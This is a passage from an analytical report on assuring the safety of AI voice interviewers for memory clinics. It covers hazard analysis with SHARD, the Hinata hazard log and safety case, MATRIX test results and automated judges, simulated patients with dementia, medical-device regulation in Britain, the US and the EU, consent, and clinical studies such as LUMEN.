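A dementia interview can also produce a hazard when the software has no fault. A man who does not know that he kicks in his sleep will say no when asked about it, even if the program records his wrong answer accurately. Aftab's thesis includes patients among the sources of hazards, but the causes it lists for them are accent, speaking speed, unexpected requests and reluctance to share private information. A memory clinic would have to add forgetting and anosognosia (unawareness of one's own impairment).

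To search for failures, Aftab used a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Analysts draw every flow of information in the system, such as the patient's words going to the speech recogniser or a staff member's decision going to the hospital. For each flow, they then ask what would happen if the information were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong, and write down the likely causes, the effects and a recommendation. The right-hand column of the table shows how these guidewords might apply to a dementia interview.

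| Guideword | Example from the thesis | Illustration for a dementia interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | A reviewer enters no decision | The program never asks about dreams |
| Commission | The agent gives an out-of-context response | The summary adds a denial of something nobody discussed |
| Early | A reviewer decides before the call summary is ready | The program moves on before the wife has finished |
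| Late | A slow network delays a referral | The record arrives after the appointment |
| Value | The software assigns the wrong meaning to an answer | "Shouts at night" becomes "out at night" |

Working through every combination is slow, but it makes analysts consider flows that nobody was worried about. Three of the deviations Aftab highlights concern what staff type into a dashboard, which a team thinking only about the AI could overlook. But the method cannot find a problem in a flow that is missing from the diagram. For a memory clinic, the diagram should begin with the flow from the patient's life to what the patient knows about it, because patients with anosognosia cannot report impairments they are unaware of.

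### The hazard log of a hospital voice agent

Aftab gives the cataract agent the pseudonym Hinata. It telephones patients after surgery, asks about five symptoms (redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights) and decides whether they need to return to hospital. It predates the use of large language models for such calls and uses separate programs to recognise the patient's speech, classify its meaning, choose the next step and produce a reply.

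Before analysing Hinata, Aftab had built a taxonomy of how such agents fail, sorted into software, hardware, user and environment. The software failures are listed in order of processing. A speech recogniser may transcribe "Benazepril" (a blood pressure drug) as "Benadryl" (an allergy medicine). An agent may also get the words right but mistake their purpose. In one published exchange, a user said that her husband was losing consciousness, and the agent asked for his name so it could look up his contact details. Aftab added a category for the staff who review calls after the Hinata analysis showed that they could fail too.

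The analysis identified four main failure modes. The software can misclassify an answer, or record a wrong or missing value. A human reviewer can override the software with an invalid or premature decision, or delay a referral. Aftab then linked these failures to four clinical hazards, which the developers and clinicians rated in workshops. Each hazard's risk score is its likelihood multiplied by its severity, both rated from 1 to 5.

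| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A patient with warning symptoms is not referred | Low (2) | Major (4) | 8 |
| A patient without a serious problem is referred | Low (2) | Minor (2) | 4 |
| A referral comes too late | Low (2) | Major (4) | 8 |
| The agent has the wrong patient | Low (2) | Major (4) | 8 |

A score of 8 falls in the "undesirable" band, which calls for strong safeguards, while a 4 is acceptable with routine monitoring. Missed referrals score higher than unnecessary ones because an untreated detached retina can permanently damage sight.

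The scores are less cautious than they appear. The thesis describes its risk ratings as initial ones, made before any safeguards, but workshop participants rated a missed referral as unlikely partly because the agent confirms symptoms with the patient and staff review calls. The score of 8 is therefore already based on the assumption that these safeguards work. Staff review a call when the software is uncertain or when the call is picked for routine sampling, so if the software is confident and wrong, the error may go unnoticed unless the call is in the sample.

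Aftab derived requirements from the hazards at three levels. The system must let patients confirm or correct its interpretation of what they say, fall back to a safer response when its confidence is low, and show reviewers the transcript and its interpretation. The language-understanding model must find at least 90% of critical answers and recognise at least 90% of off-topic remarks. Its training data must contain at least 20 distinct examples of each symptom, and the developers must retrain the model at least quarterly, or sooner if its live accuracy drops by more than 3%.

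These numbers came from workshops with the developers and their own statistics. A 90% target lets the model miss one critical answer in ten, so the case for safety depends on a later step catching it. The training-data requirements would make little sense for the Emory agent or LUMEN, whose language models did not learn each symptom from twenty labelled examples. According to the thesis, its taxonomy may not cover such models. The requirements for the whole system transfer much better, because any interviewer should confirm critical answers and any reviewer needs to see what the patient actually said.

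Aftab showed the results to a chief technology officer who had worked on Hinata's design and two clinicians who knew the follow-up service. All three found the hazards realistic. A medical director described the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that would help a hospital board show it had reduced the risks. Both the technical and clinical interviewees regarded human review as essential, and the technology officer said the fallback ultimately led to a person.

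That confidence is hard to reconcile with a log where two of the four failure modes are mistakes by the reviewer. A fallible reviewer is still better than none, but human review needs its own requirements, such as a maximum waiting time and a measured miss rate. The interviews are also weak evidence that the log is complete, because they lasted 30 to 40 minutes and no patients helped identify failures or judge the results.

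### An illustrative entry for a memory clinic

The following hazard log entry is hypothetical. It concerns a man who acts out his dreams, which is one of the four core features of Lewy body dementia.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | The record does not show that the patient acts out his dreams |
| Causes | The program skips the topic, or asks two questions at once and gets a single "no". The patient does not know. His wife keeps quiet in front of him. The software mishears her. The summary leaves out her answer. |
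| Hazard | The specialist works from a history that lacks a core feature of Lewy body dementia |
| Harm | The specialist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, and the patient later has a severe reaction to an antipsychotic |
| Severity | Major or worse |
| Likelihood | Unknown |
| Preventive controls | A checklist outside the language model keeps the interview open until the program has asked the question on its own. The program also questions the bed partner separately. |
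| Mitigating controls | The record shows "not discussed" or "denied, not corroborated". A doctor asks the bed partner before prescribing an antipsychotic. |

No single control covers all the causes. A checklist catches a skipped topic, but if the program combines the dream question with one about snoring, a poorly designed checklist will mark both as done. Separate interviews help when a wife is withholding the symptom to protect her husband's feelings. If the man sleeps alone, neither control will reveal the symptom, and the most useful step is to record that nobody has confirmed his answer.

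The likelihood is unknown because the Emory study had too few cases to estimate how often its agent misses this symptom. Rating it "low" because there is a checklist would repeat the weakness in Hinata's scores.

Each control needs its own evidence. To test the checklist, the team could count how many interviews end without the dream question. It would need 149 consecutive interviews without an omission to show with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below 2%. The team could use simulated patients for most of these interviews, because the test mainly measures the program's behaviour.

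The team would need real couples to show that the interview finds the symptom. It could recruit patients whose dream enactment a sleep study has confirmed, and have the program interview each patient and bed partner without access to the sleep study result. If it recorded the symptom in all of the first 29 patients, the team could be 95% confident that the program's sensitivity was above 90%. If the program missed one, the team would need 46 patients to reach the same confidence. Finally, to test the record itself, the team could show specialists some cases marked "not discussed" and others where the item is absent, and count how often they ask about dreams in each group.

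### Safety cases and ethics assurance cases

A hazard log lists dangers and controls. A safety case assembles them into an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aftab drew Hinata's safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with the main claim at the top, followed by the strategy for supporting it, narrower claims, and the evidence at the bottom. Boxes at the side give the conditions under which each claim holds.

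Hinata's top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for follow-up after surgery within a defined clinical pathway. Four claims support it, one for each hazard. The claim about missed referrals is divided by stage of processing: recognising speech, understanding it, deciding what to do and replying. Claims about the model and its data support the understanding stage, and test results, such as the share of critical answers the model finds, support those claims. Separate confidence arguments give reasons to trust the evidence, for example that the five symptoms are the right ones to ask about.

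This layout lets a critic object to a particular step, such as the assumption that the four stages are functionally independent. The thesis's own taxonomy explains how a single misheard word can make the next stage misinterpret the patient's answer. If speech recognition and language understanding each preserve 90% of critical answers, and their errors are independent, only 81% remain intact after both. Each stage would meet a 90% target, so the developers would find the problem only by testing whole calls.

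A safety case can also show where evidence is missing. Aftab built one for a prototype chatbot that calculates insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy, and marked as "undeveloped" the claim that the chatbot managed the risk of misunderstanding a patient with high confidence, because it had no reliable way to detect when this had happened. A safety case written today for an AI interviewer in a memory clinic would have to mark several claims as undeveloped, including the claim that the program finds enough of the features that distinguish Lewy body dementia from Alzheimer's.

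A system can be acceptably safe on average while most of the remaining risk falls on a few people. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses the same notation to set out an ethics assurance case for Dora, a telephone agent made by Ufonia, which employed three of the paper's six authors. The top claim is that using Dora is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably object. To support this claim, the team lists the benefits, risks of harm and limits on autonomy for each affected group, then asks whether their distribution is fair. The case also requires transparency so that outsiders can check the reasoning.

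The early findings included a risk to the autonomy of frontline clinicians, which the developers of a patient-facing tool might not look for. In a memory clinic, the same exercise would probably show that the tool affects some patients differently from others. A woman who brings her daughter may get a fuller history than before, while a man who lives alone and speaks English as a second language may get one with more transcription errors and nobody to correct them. If there are many more patients like her, the average record improves even though records like his get worse. A safety case with one overall accuracy target could miss this, so the target should apply to each group separately.

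### Turning hazards into test conversations

*MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) converted a hazard analysis into automated tests. Several of its authors work for Ufonia. Ibrahim Habli supervised Aftab's thesis and co-wrote both *MATRIX* and the Dora paper, so the three works are not independent support for the approach.

AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist used SHARD to compile a library of 17 types of patient input, 28 expected behaviours and 40 hazardous scenarios. In one type of input, the patient is unsure about a symptom or has not answered. The interviewer should make no assumption and should leave the point open in any summary. The hazardous scenario is that it assumes something the patient never said, and so records a symptom that was never discussed as one the patient denied.

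A simulated patient acts out each type of input, and an automated judge reads the conversation and passes or fails the interviewer. The tests cover ten clinical areas, including cataract follow-up, heart failure and urinary infections, but not dementia. The team chose common and relatively simple kinds of care, with short lists of symptoms to check.

Five language models each acted as the interviewer in 420 conversations. The table gives their overall pass rates and their results in four scenarios that would matter in a memory clinic.

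| Interviewer | All scenarios | Emergency within the clinic's subject | Emergency outside it | Symptom needing follow-up questions | Patient unsure or has not answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 30% | 40% | 57% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 30% | 60% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47% | 7% | 7% | 40% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 77% |
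| Average | 52% | 18% | 33% | 41% | 73% |

The average pass rates for emergencies, 18% and 33%, are alarmingly low, partly because the two weakest models lower them considerably and partly because the pass mark was strict. An interviewer failed if it dismissed the danger, but it could also fail for telling a patient to call an ambulance when its instructions contained no such advice. Lim and colleagues included this rule because a hospital does not want software to improvise medical advice. Yet a patient with chest pain is much safer being told to call an ambulance than being falsely reassured. The pass rate counts both responses as failures, so it does not show how often the models ignored an emergency.

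The results on follow-up questions are easier to interpret. They are also arguably more relevant to dementia, because a memory history depends on follow-up questions about when a change began and what it has stopped the patient from doing. An interviewer failed if it skipped a necessary follow-up, asked the wrong one, or pursued a symptom the patient did not have. The best model passed only 60% of the time, even with short symptom lists.

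Newer models have replaced all five and do better on a related test. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Health AI, tested ten models on the same 1,200 simulated primary care scenarios. Each model could book appointments, handle prescriptions and start video consultations while it talked to the patient. Pass rates for judging how urgently a patient needed care ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. The leading models failed on clinical safety in 1 to 3% of cases, sometimes because they left out crisis contacts in an emergency.

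The scenarios and pass marks differ from those in *MATRIX*, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show how much models improved in a year. Agents often failed by carrying out an administrative request without asking about the patient's condition. For example, a wife might phone a memory clinic to bring forward her husband's appointment because he has "got much worse since Tuesday". An agent that only finds her an earlier date would miss a possible delirium.

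### How far to trust an automated judge

These methods depend on the automated judge because nobody could read thousands of test conversations for every new version of a program. Lim and colleagues tested their judge on 240 synthetic conversations. A language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote 80 safe conversations, then rewrote each one twice to introduce a specified hazard, which produced 160 hazardous versions. Ten clinicians, one for each clinical area, labelled the same conversations using the same criteria as the judge.

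| | Sensitivity to hazards | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.999 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Clinicians | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The team chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge because it missed almost no hazardous conversations. It also wrongly flagged about one in six safe conversations, as the clinicians did. Even so, 93% of its warnings in the test were correct, because two-thirds of the conversations were hazardous. If a clinic used it to check 1,000 real interviews, 50 of which contained a hazard, it would flag nearly all 50 along with about 150 safe ones. Only about a quarter of its warnings would then be correct.

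The judge's strictness also makes the results of the 2,100 interviews look somewhat worse than they were. If it wrongly failed 16% of safe conversations there too, Gemini's true pass rate as an interviewer was about 82%, not 69%. The average pass rate for emergencies would rise only to about 21% within the clinic's subject and 39% outside it, so false alarms cannot explain the poor results. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own interviews, which received the highest overall score. That score may be accurate, but a second judge from another developer would have been a useful check.

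The near-perfect sensitivity probably depends on how the team made the test. A model told to insert a particular hazard may make it fairly obvious, and the judge was looking for hazards from the same library. Real mistakes are often less obvious. Only one clinician labelled each conversation, so the study cannot show how often two clinicians would disagree.

The Emory transcripts are a harder test because their errors arose in conversations with real patients. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the transcripts, and it agreed only moderately with two human raters about when the agent had misunderstood a participant (0.49 and 0.65, corrected for chance). The raters agreed about as well with each other (0.52). The model agreed more closely with them on the simpler question of whether the agent had left the participant an opportunity to answer (0.72 and 0.86).

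These figures are not directly comparable with those in *MATRIX*, because they measure agreement with people, whereas *MATRIX* measured detection of errors that a model had planted. But the agreement figures suggest that the best judge may be limited as much by the question it is asked as by the model, because no judge can agree closely with two trained people who disagree about what counts as a misunderstanding.

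The dream-enactment checklist depends on judging whether a topic was covered, and agreement on that was also imperfect. When labelling each topic as covered, partly covered or missed, Claude agreed with the two people 70% and 79% of the time, and they agreed with each other 76% of the time. A team that let a model decide whether the interview had properly covered dreams would therefore get many disputable answers. It would do better to define completion narrowly, for example as a separate question about dreams followed by a reply that answers it, and have people check a sample.

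Vatanparvar and colleagues had a jury of several models score each conversation against 102 criteria written with clinicians. The jury agreed with licensed clinicians in 79 to 93% of ratings, at least as often as clinicians agreed with one another. This was "adjacent" agreement, which normally counts scores one point apart as a match. On the study's five-point scale, two raters scoring at random would agree this way 52% of the time, so the result is encouraging but less impressive than it first appears.

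A memory clinic could test a judge more directly using the clinic's own interviews. Staff could take transcripts in which a patient described acting out his dreams, delete that exchange from half of them, and ask the judge which ones lack it. They could then make the errors subtler by leaving in the question and removing the reply, or by changing "he shouts" to "he's out". This would show which mistakes the judge can find in the rambling conversations it would have to read.

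### Whether a simulated patient can have dementia

Automated tests also need simulated patients, which let developers repeat a rare or dangerous situation as often as they like. The interruption study used them to interrupt the interviewer at exactly the same point each time. Their value depends on whether they cause the same problems as real patients.

Lim and colleagues checked their simulated patient in three steps. A human factors researcher first tested whether each candidate model followed its script, then ranked 28 conversations for realism. Llama 3.3 70B performed best. The team then showed 13 members of the public four pairs of unlabelled transcripts about bone health, each pairing a real appointment with a simulated one. Most participants picked the simulated conversation as more realistic in three of the four pairs.

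This is a good result for patients who need a routine check on their bone medicine, but the participants' reasons suggest a problem for simulating dementia. Several thought that confusing or ambiguous answers made a patient less realistic, and one objected to a patient who was "all over the place". Another found it implausible that somebody would be unsure whether they had broken a bone. In a memory clinic, some real patients are vague, contradict themselves and forget important events. If developers chose a simulated patient by asking the general public which one sounded real, they could remove the behaviour they most needed to test.

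*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to vary simulated patients. It describes patients built to test a program that helps people with depression choose an antidepressant. Each patient had a medical history based on real American health records, a level of health literacy, and a manner that was cooperative, distracted or adversarial. The simulator rewrote facts in the patient's own style, so that "individual psychotherapy" became "talked to someone". It also marked which fact each phrase stood for, then removed the marks before passing the text to the program. The researchers could therefore check exactly which facts the program had failed to recognise.

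Across 500 conversations, the simulator expressed 96.6% of medical facts accurately. The program's first choice of medical concept was correct 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with proficient health literacy, but only 47.6% of the time for those with limited literacy. Its recommendations were also less accurate for the limited-literacy group. The facts were equally available in both groups, so the drop in accuracy came from how the patients expressed them.

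That gap may be a different size in real patients. The language model may have exaggerated limited literacy, and annotators agreed less on patients' language styles (kappa 0.61) than on their behaviour (0.93). The study also concerned depression rather than cognitive decline, and distraction differs from forgetfulness. Still, an AI interviewer tested only on articulate patients would probably appear more accurate than it is.

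Cognitive impairment is harder to simulate than plain wording. A language model has its entire script available for every reply, so it has to imitate forgetting. The simulated patient might say "I can't remember" at every opportunity, while a real patient may give a confident and detailed account that is wrong, or repeat a story from five minutes earlier. Lack of awareness is even harder to simulate. A script that reads "You act out your dreams but do not know it" gives the model a fact that the patient is unaware of, so its replies may hint at the symptom in a way that no unaware patient could.

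Developers could withhold a symptom from the model playing the patient. They would keep a hidden sheet of what is true, for example that a man has kicked in his sleep for six years, and give that fact only to a second model playing his wife. The model playing the husband could then deny the symptom without having to conceal it, because its script doesn't mention it. The wife's script could tell her to stay silent while he is present. The developers would score the final record against the hidden sheet, which would also show them any symptoms that neither speaker mentioned. Real interviews don't allow this check, because nobody has a complete list of a real patient's symptoms.

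Some features of real patients would remain difficult to simulate. The conversations in *MATRIX* are written, so they lack long pauses, quiet voices and bad telephone lines. Fluctuating alertness changes how a person speaks from one hour to the next, and imitating it convincingly would require recordings of people who have it. The psychiatric intake study also suggested that simulated patients can be too easy to interview.

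A memory clinic can check whether simulated patients are too easy by comparing the interviewer's failures with them to its failures with real patients. With real patients, the Emory agent recorded a false "no" for about one in six of the symptoms on which it got a clear answer. If the same agent misses one in fifty with simulated patients, the simulation is too easy, however natural the conversations sound. Developers should also compare which symptoms it misses and how often interviews end early. The 30 Emory interviews are enough for a rough comparison, and the planned studies at several sites could allow a much better one.

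## Regulation, clinical studies and monitoring in use

Whether anyone outside the development team must check an AI interviewer's test results depends largely on whether the law classifies the program as a medical device. The law classifies a product by its maker's intended purpose, so the same language model can be a regulated device in one product and ordinary office software in another.

### When an interviewer becomes a medical device

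The same AI interviewer could be built in three versions. The transcript version stores what people say, as the Emory agent does. The highlighting version also picks out symptoms for the clinician, and the diagnosing version suggests which disease the person may have.

In Great Britain, the closest guidance for AI interviewers from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026), which covers software that turns speech into text or other documents. Software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device under this guidance, but software that suggests diagnoses is, even if its maker adds a disclaimer.

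The transcript version is hard to classify because all nine of the guidance's examples start from a clinician's conversation or dictation, and none involves software that asks the questions. A maker could argue that a transcript adds nothing to what people said. The MHRA could reply that the program's questions, which were chosen to help diagnose dementia, determined what people talked about.

Marketing claims could determine whether an AI interviewer counts as a medical device. In one of the examples, an ordinary scribe becomes a device because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes. The Health Research Authority's summary of the LUMEN clinic study mentions better diagnostic accuracy as a possible benefit. Researchers can say that about a study, but a company that made the same claim in a brochure would probably be selling a medical device. The LUMEN team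 seems to expect regulation anyway, since its study description, reproduced in TrialX's *Large Language Model for Understanding and Monitoring Elderly Neurocognition*, presents the work as a foundation for approval as "Software as a Medical Device".

Whether the highlighting version counts as a medical device depends on how the program chooses what to highlight. Copying "falls: yes" into a form resembles producing the structured data that the MHRA leaves unregulated. But if the program moves "acts out his dreams" to the top because it suggests Lewy body disease, it adds a judgement that nobody made in the conversation, and so looks like a medical device.

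Makers of the lowest-risk devices (Class I) can declare their own compliance. From Class IIa upwards, an independent approved body must certify the product. Software belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". This includes software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis and software whose maker claims it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. Taking a history is arguably such a task, so even a modest AI interviewer could need outside certification once it counts as a device.

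In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from the device rules if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out one of them, that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. The other three are that it must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional review the basis for any recommendation.

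An AI interviewer fits this exemption badly because its users include the patient or relative it interviews as well as the clinician who reads its output. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. The transcript version might instead qualify under another part of the Act, which exempts some electronic patient records if the software does not interpret them.

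Software that gives a specific diagnostic output, as the diagnosing version does, also fails the criterion about supporting professionals, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA softened its position in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will not enforce the device rules against a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is unlikely to help much in a memory clinic, where several diseases may fit the history and a patient may have two of them.

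In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. The maker of an AI interviewer might have to justify a lower class, since missing Lewy body dementia can lead to a dangerous prescription. The same regulation applies in Northern Ireland, so a British maker may have to meet both EU and British rules.

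The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk AI, including AI that is a medical device needing outside certification or a safety component of one. The maker must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the product so that people can oversee it. These duties were not yet binding on medical devices in late 2026. The Act originally applied them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement.

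| Version | Great Britain | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stores a transcript | Unclear, because no official example has software asking the questions | Possibly exempt as a patient record | Probably not a device if it only stores and transmits, with the same doubt about the questions |
| Highlights symptoms | Depends on whether it adds a clinical judgement | Possibly exempt for the clinician's view, but not clearly for the conversation | Probably a device, Class IIa or higher |
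| Suggests a diagnosis | A device, probably Class IIa | Usually a device if it names one disease | A device, Class IIa or higher, and high-risk under the AI Act |

These are interpretations of general rules, and a regulator could decide differently about a particular product. Under these interpretations, companies have an incentive to avoid certification by removing the diagnosis and keeping their claims modest, even though the questions, and therefore the missed symptoms, stay the same.

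The FDA has begun to consider rules for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October. One idea in the paper is to rate software separately on its autonomy and on how serious the consequences of an error could be. An AI interviewer that only records answers would rate low for autonomy, but the consequences could be very serious if it missed an emergency.

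*FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the paper also raises the possibility of stronger controls on software for patients, who may be less able to recognise errors. People with dementia are a clear example. None of this is law yet. In September, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

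### What makers, hospitals and clinicians must do

England has two safety standards for health software that apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so they would probably cover a transcript-only interviewer too. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes both. DCB0129 applies to the maker, which must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the hospital that installs the software. The hospital cannot simply adopt the maker's assessment, because some hazards are local. For example, the maker's hazard log will not include the risk that a clinic receives interview records by email and nobody checks the inbox on Fridays.

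NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the standards are legally required, but the national review says only that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from software suppliers.

The current standards date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not adequately cover AI. Focus groups for the review also wanted stronger monitoring after installation. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

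In July, NHS England and the MHRA gave hospital boards more specific instructions in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The letter concerns ambient voice tools, but most of it would suit an AI interviewer. Boards should check that a product has any certification it needs, train staff in its limits and keep monitoring the risks. They should also review new features, since an update that adds suggested diagnoses could turn an unregulated product into a medical device.

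Clinicians must review and validate the software's output before relying on it for a patient's care. For an AI interviewer's record, this includes asking again about important problems the patient denied. The hospital has to leave time for these questions in the appointment, or clinicians will mostly not ask them.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, addressed this problem in its September 2026 report. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a proposal for contracts between makers and hospitals that set out each side's risk controls, partly so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also noted that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, that regulators know little about their risks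 and benefits, and that some may need more oversight before use. The government has not yet responded formally.

### Consent when a patient's capacity may be impaired

The nearest official advice on consent is NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which covers scribes rather than interviewers. It allows staff to rely on implied consent when they use a scribe for a patient's own care, provided they tell the patient at the start and respect a refusal. A clinician using a scribe is in the room to explain it and to notice if the patient looks confused. A program that telephones someone at home would need another way to do both.

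In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as specific to a decision and a time. People have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself mean that someone lacks capacity. Many memory clinic patients can decide whether to talk to a computer about their memory, even if they could not make decisions about selling a house. A patient whose alertness fluctuates may be able to decide one day but not when the program calls two days later.

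Under the scribe guidance, if a patient lacks capacity, staff should look for someone with legal authority to decide and for any sign that the patient objected in the past. If they find neither, they must act in the patient's best interests. The relative who acts as informant does not automatically have legal authority, so a daughter's agreement to be interviewed is not consent on her father's behalf.

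A language model should not judge whether a patient has the capacity to consent. A staff member could explain the interview beforehand, ask the patient to describe in his own words what will happen, and record the result. The program could repeat the main points at the start of the interview and halfway through, because a patient may agree sensibly and forget 20 minutes later that a computer is recording him. If he asks who is calling, the program should explain before it asks anything else.

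Patients can also request copies of their data, which under the guidance include recordings and transcripts as well as finished notes. This complicates private interviews with informants. The law gives some protection to information about other people, but the program could not truthfully tell a wife that her husband will never see what she said about him.

The guidance allows a hospital to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Hospitals using an AI interviewer should probably keep both for monitoring for some time. Without them, nobody can later establish whether the patient denied hallucinations or the program never asked. Keeping the files indefinitely would be a poor alternative, since they may contain family accusations and details about money. A clinic could keep each recording until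 it has made a diagnosis and checked any sample it needs for monitoring, then delete it.

The hospital should normally be the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data are used, and the supplier should act on its instructions. The hospital should also make sure that the supplier uses patients' interviews only for their care. The scribe guidance does not cover research or training new AI models, so a company that wanted to use old interviews to improve its product would have to meet other requirements.

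### The LUMEN clinic study

The clinic study tests LUMEN with human participants, whereas Harrison and colleagues used synthetic dialogues. It received a favourable ethics opinion in March 2025 and enrolled its first participant on 19 March 2026.

Syfrah (2026) reproduces the study's registry entry, NCT07347431. The target is 60 participants, made up of 20 to 30 pairs of patients and carers plus 8 to 10 clinicians. The only site is North Tyneside General Hospital. When last updated in April 2026, the entry listed the study as recruiting and due for completion on 31 December 2026.

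Each carer uses LUMEN on a laptop or tablet for 20 to 30 minutes, then fills in two questionnaires, the System Usability Scale and a measure of mental workload. The team treats a usability score of 70 or more out of 100 as good, and LUMEN averaged 78.1 in its earlier evaluation. Clinicians read the resulting histories, judge how complete and useful they are, and fill in the same questionnaires. The researchers will also interview about ten carers and four or five clinicians.

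These two questionnaires are the study's primary outcomes, so it could succeed on both without showing that LUMEN records symptoms correctly. The longer description on TrialX adds exploratory analyses of how well LUMEN's output agrees with the clinicians' assessments and how accurate it is against the clinical diagnosis. But the study has only 30 patients, and a disease that affects one in ten such patients would appear about three times. The study may reveal an obvious failure with Lewy body dementia, but it cannot usefully estimate how often LUMEN identifies the disease correctly.

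Carers use LUMEN after a routine memory clinic appointment, although the finished product is meant for use beforehand. This order protects patients because the clinician has already taken a history, which cannot be affected by anything LUMEN misses. It is also a reasonable way to find out whether carers can use the software, understand the questions and tolerate the experience.

Interviewing carers after the appointment makes their histories harder to interpret. A carer who has just spent up to two hours answering a nurse's questions has had time to remember dates and examples, and may have learned from the nurse that acting out dreams matters. If the clinician has mentioned Lewy body dementia, the carer may describe hallucinations more readily. These effects would make LUMEN look better than it would before an appointment. Tiredness could have the opposite effect, and a carer who has already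 explained everything once may give shorter answers. The study cannot separate these influences.

The LUMEN study also cannot measure any time saved, or show whether a clinician would trust a false "no" and skip a question, because the appointment is over before LUMEN starts. The Emory study could not show either of these, because its specialists did not see the transcripts. A later LUMEN study could randomly assign half of the carers to use the program before the appointment and half to use it afterwards. If the carers who used it before the appointment reported fewer symptoms, the difference would show how much the appointment had helped.

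To take part, both the patient and the carer must be able to give informed consent, and the carer needs basic English literacy. These rules are understandable for an early study, but they exclude patients who can no longer consent, for whom a relative's account matters most, and carers with little English, who may have the most trouble with the software. The team is holding workshops with community groups on language and culture. These should improve the design but will not measure accuracy for those groups.

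### Studies with real patients in other specialties

Clinical testing has gone further in other fields. In the Boston study, none of the 100 supervised conversations between real patients and Google's AMIE needed to be stopped, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. Even if the rate were 1%, there would be a 37% chance of no interruptions in 100 conversations.

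The PreA trial in western China is the best model for a later stage because it assigned patients at random and let doctors use the reports in ordinary consultations. The Chinese hospitals saved time, but a memory clinic could not assume that it would too, and a shorter appointment is only worthwhile if the diagnosis is at least as good.

Neither study included a group of patients who may be unaware of their own symptoms, which is the main difficulty in dementia. Their methods are therefore more useful to a memory clinic than their results.

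Serban and Vaidyanathan (2026) describe a British project testing an automated service that talks with households in which sensors monitor a resident with dementia. Recruitment began in late August 2026. The researchers will start with basic functions, add features as users respond, and collect data for at least six months. The service handles routine contact and analyses speech for signs of decline, but it does not take a diagnostic history. The project may still show whether people with dementia will keep talking to such a system after the novelty has worn off.

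### A staged introduction

A cautious clinic would first run the program alongside usual care without using its results, then let clinicians use its records under supervision, and finally compare it with usual care in a trial. The law requires some parts of this process, while others are good practice or still proposals.

| Step | Status in Britain | Done for dementia? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical risk assessment by maker and hospital | Expected in England under DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Neither team has reported a full one |
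| Certification by an approved body | Required for devices in Class IIa and above | No, both programs are prototypes |
| Silent running | Good practice, with no general legal requirement | In part, with 30 patients at Emory |
| Supervised use | The National Commission proposes something similar for new AI models | No |
| Randomised trial | No general legal requirement | No |
| Incident reporting and surveillance by the maker | Required for medical devices | Not yet applicable |
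| Repeated double interviews | No requirement | Once, in the Emory study |

**Silent running** means the program interviews patients before their appointments, but the treating clinician does not see the result. A separate team reads each record promptly for emergencies and later compares it with the clinician's history. In the Emory pilot, a small version of this, relatives held back because they knew that nobody would use the interview for care. Silent running may therefore underestimate how much relatives would tell a system used for care.

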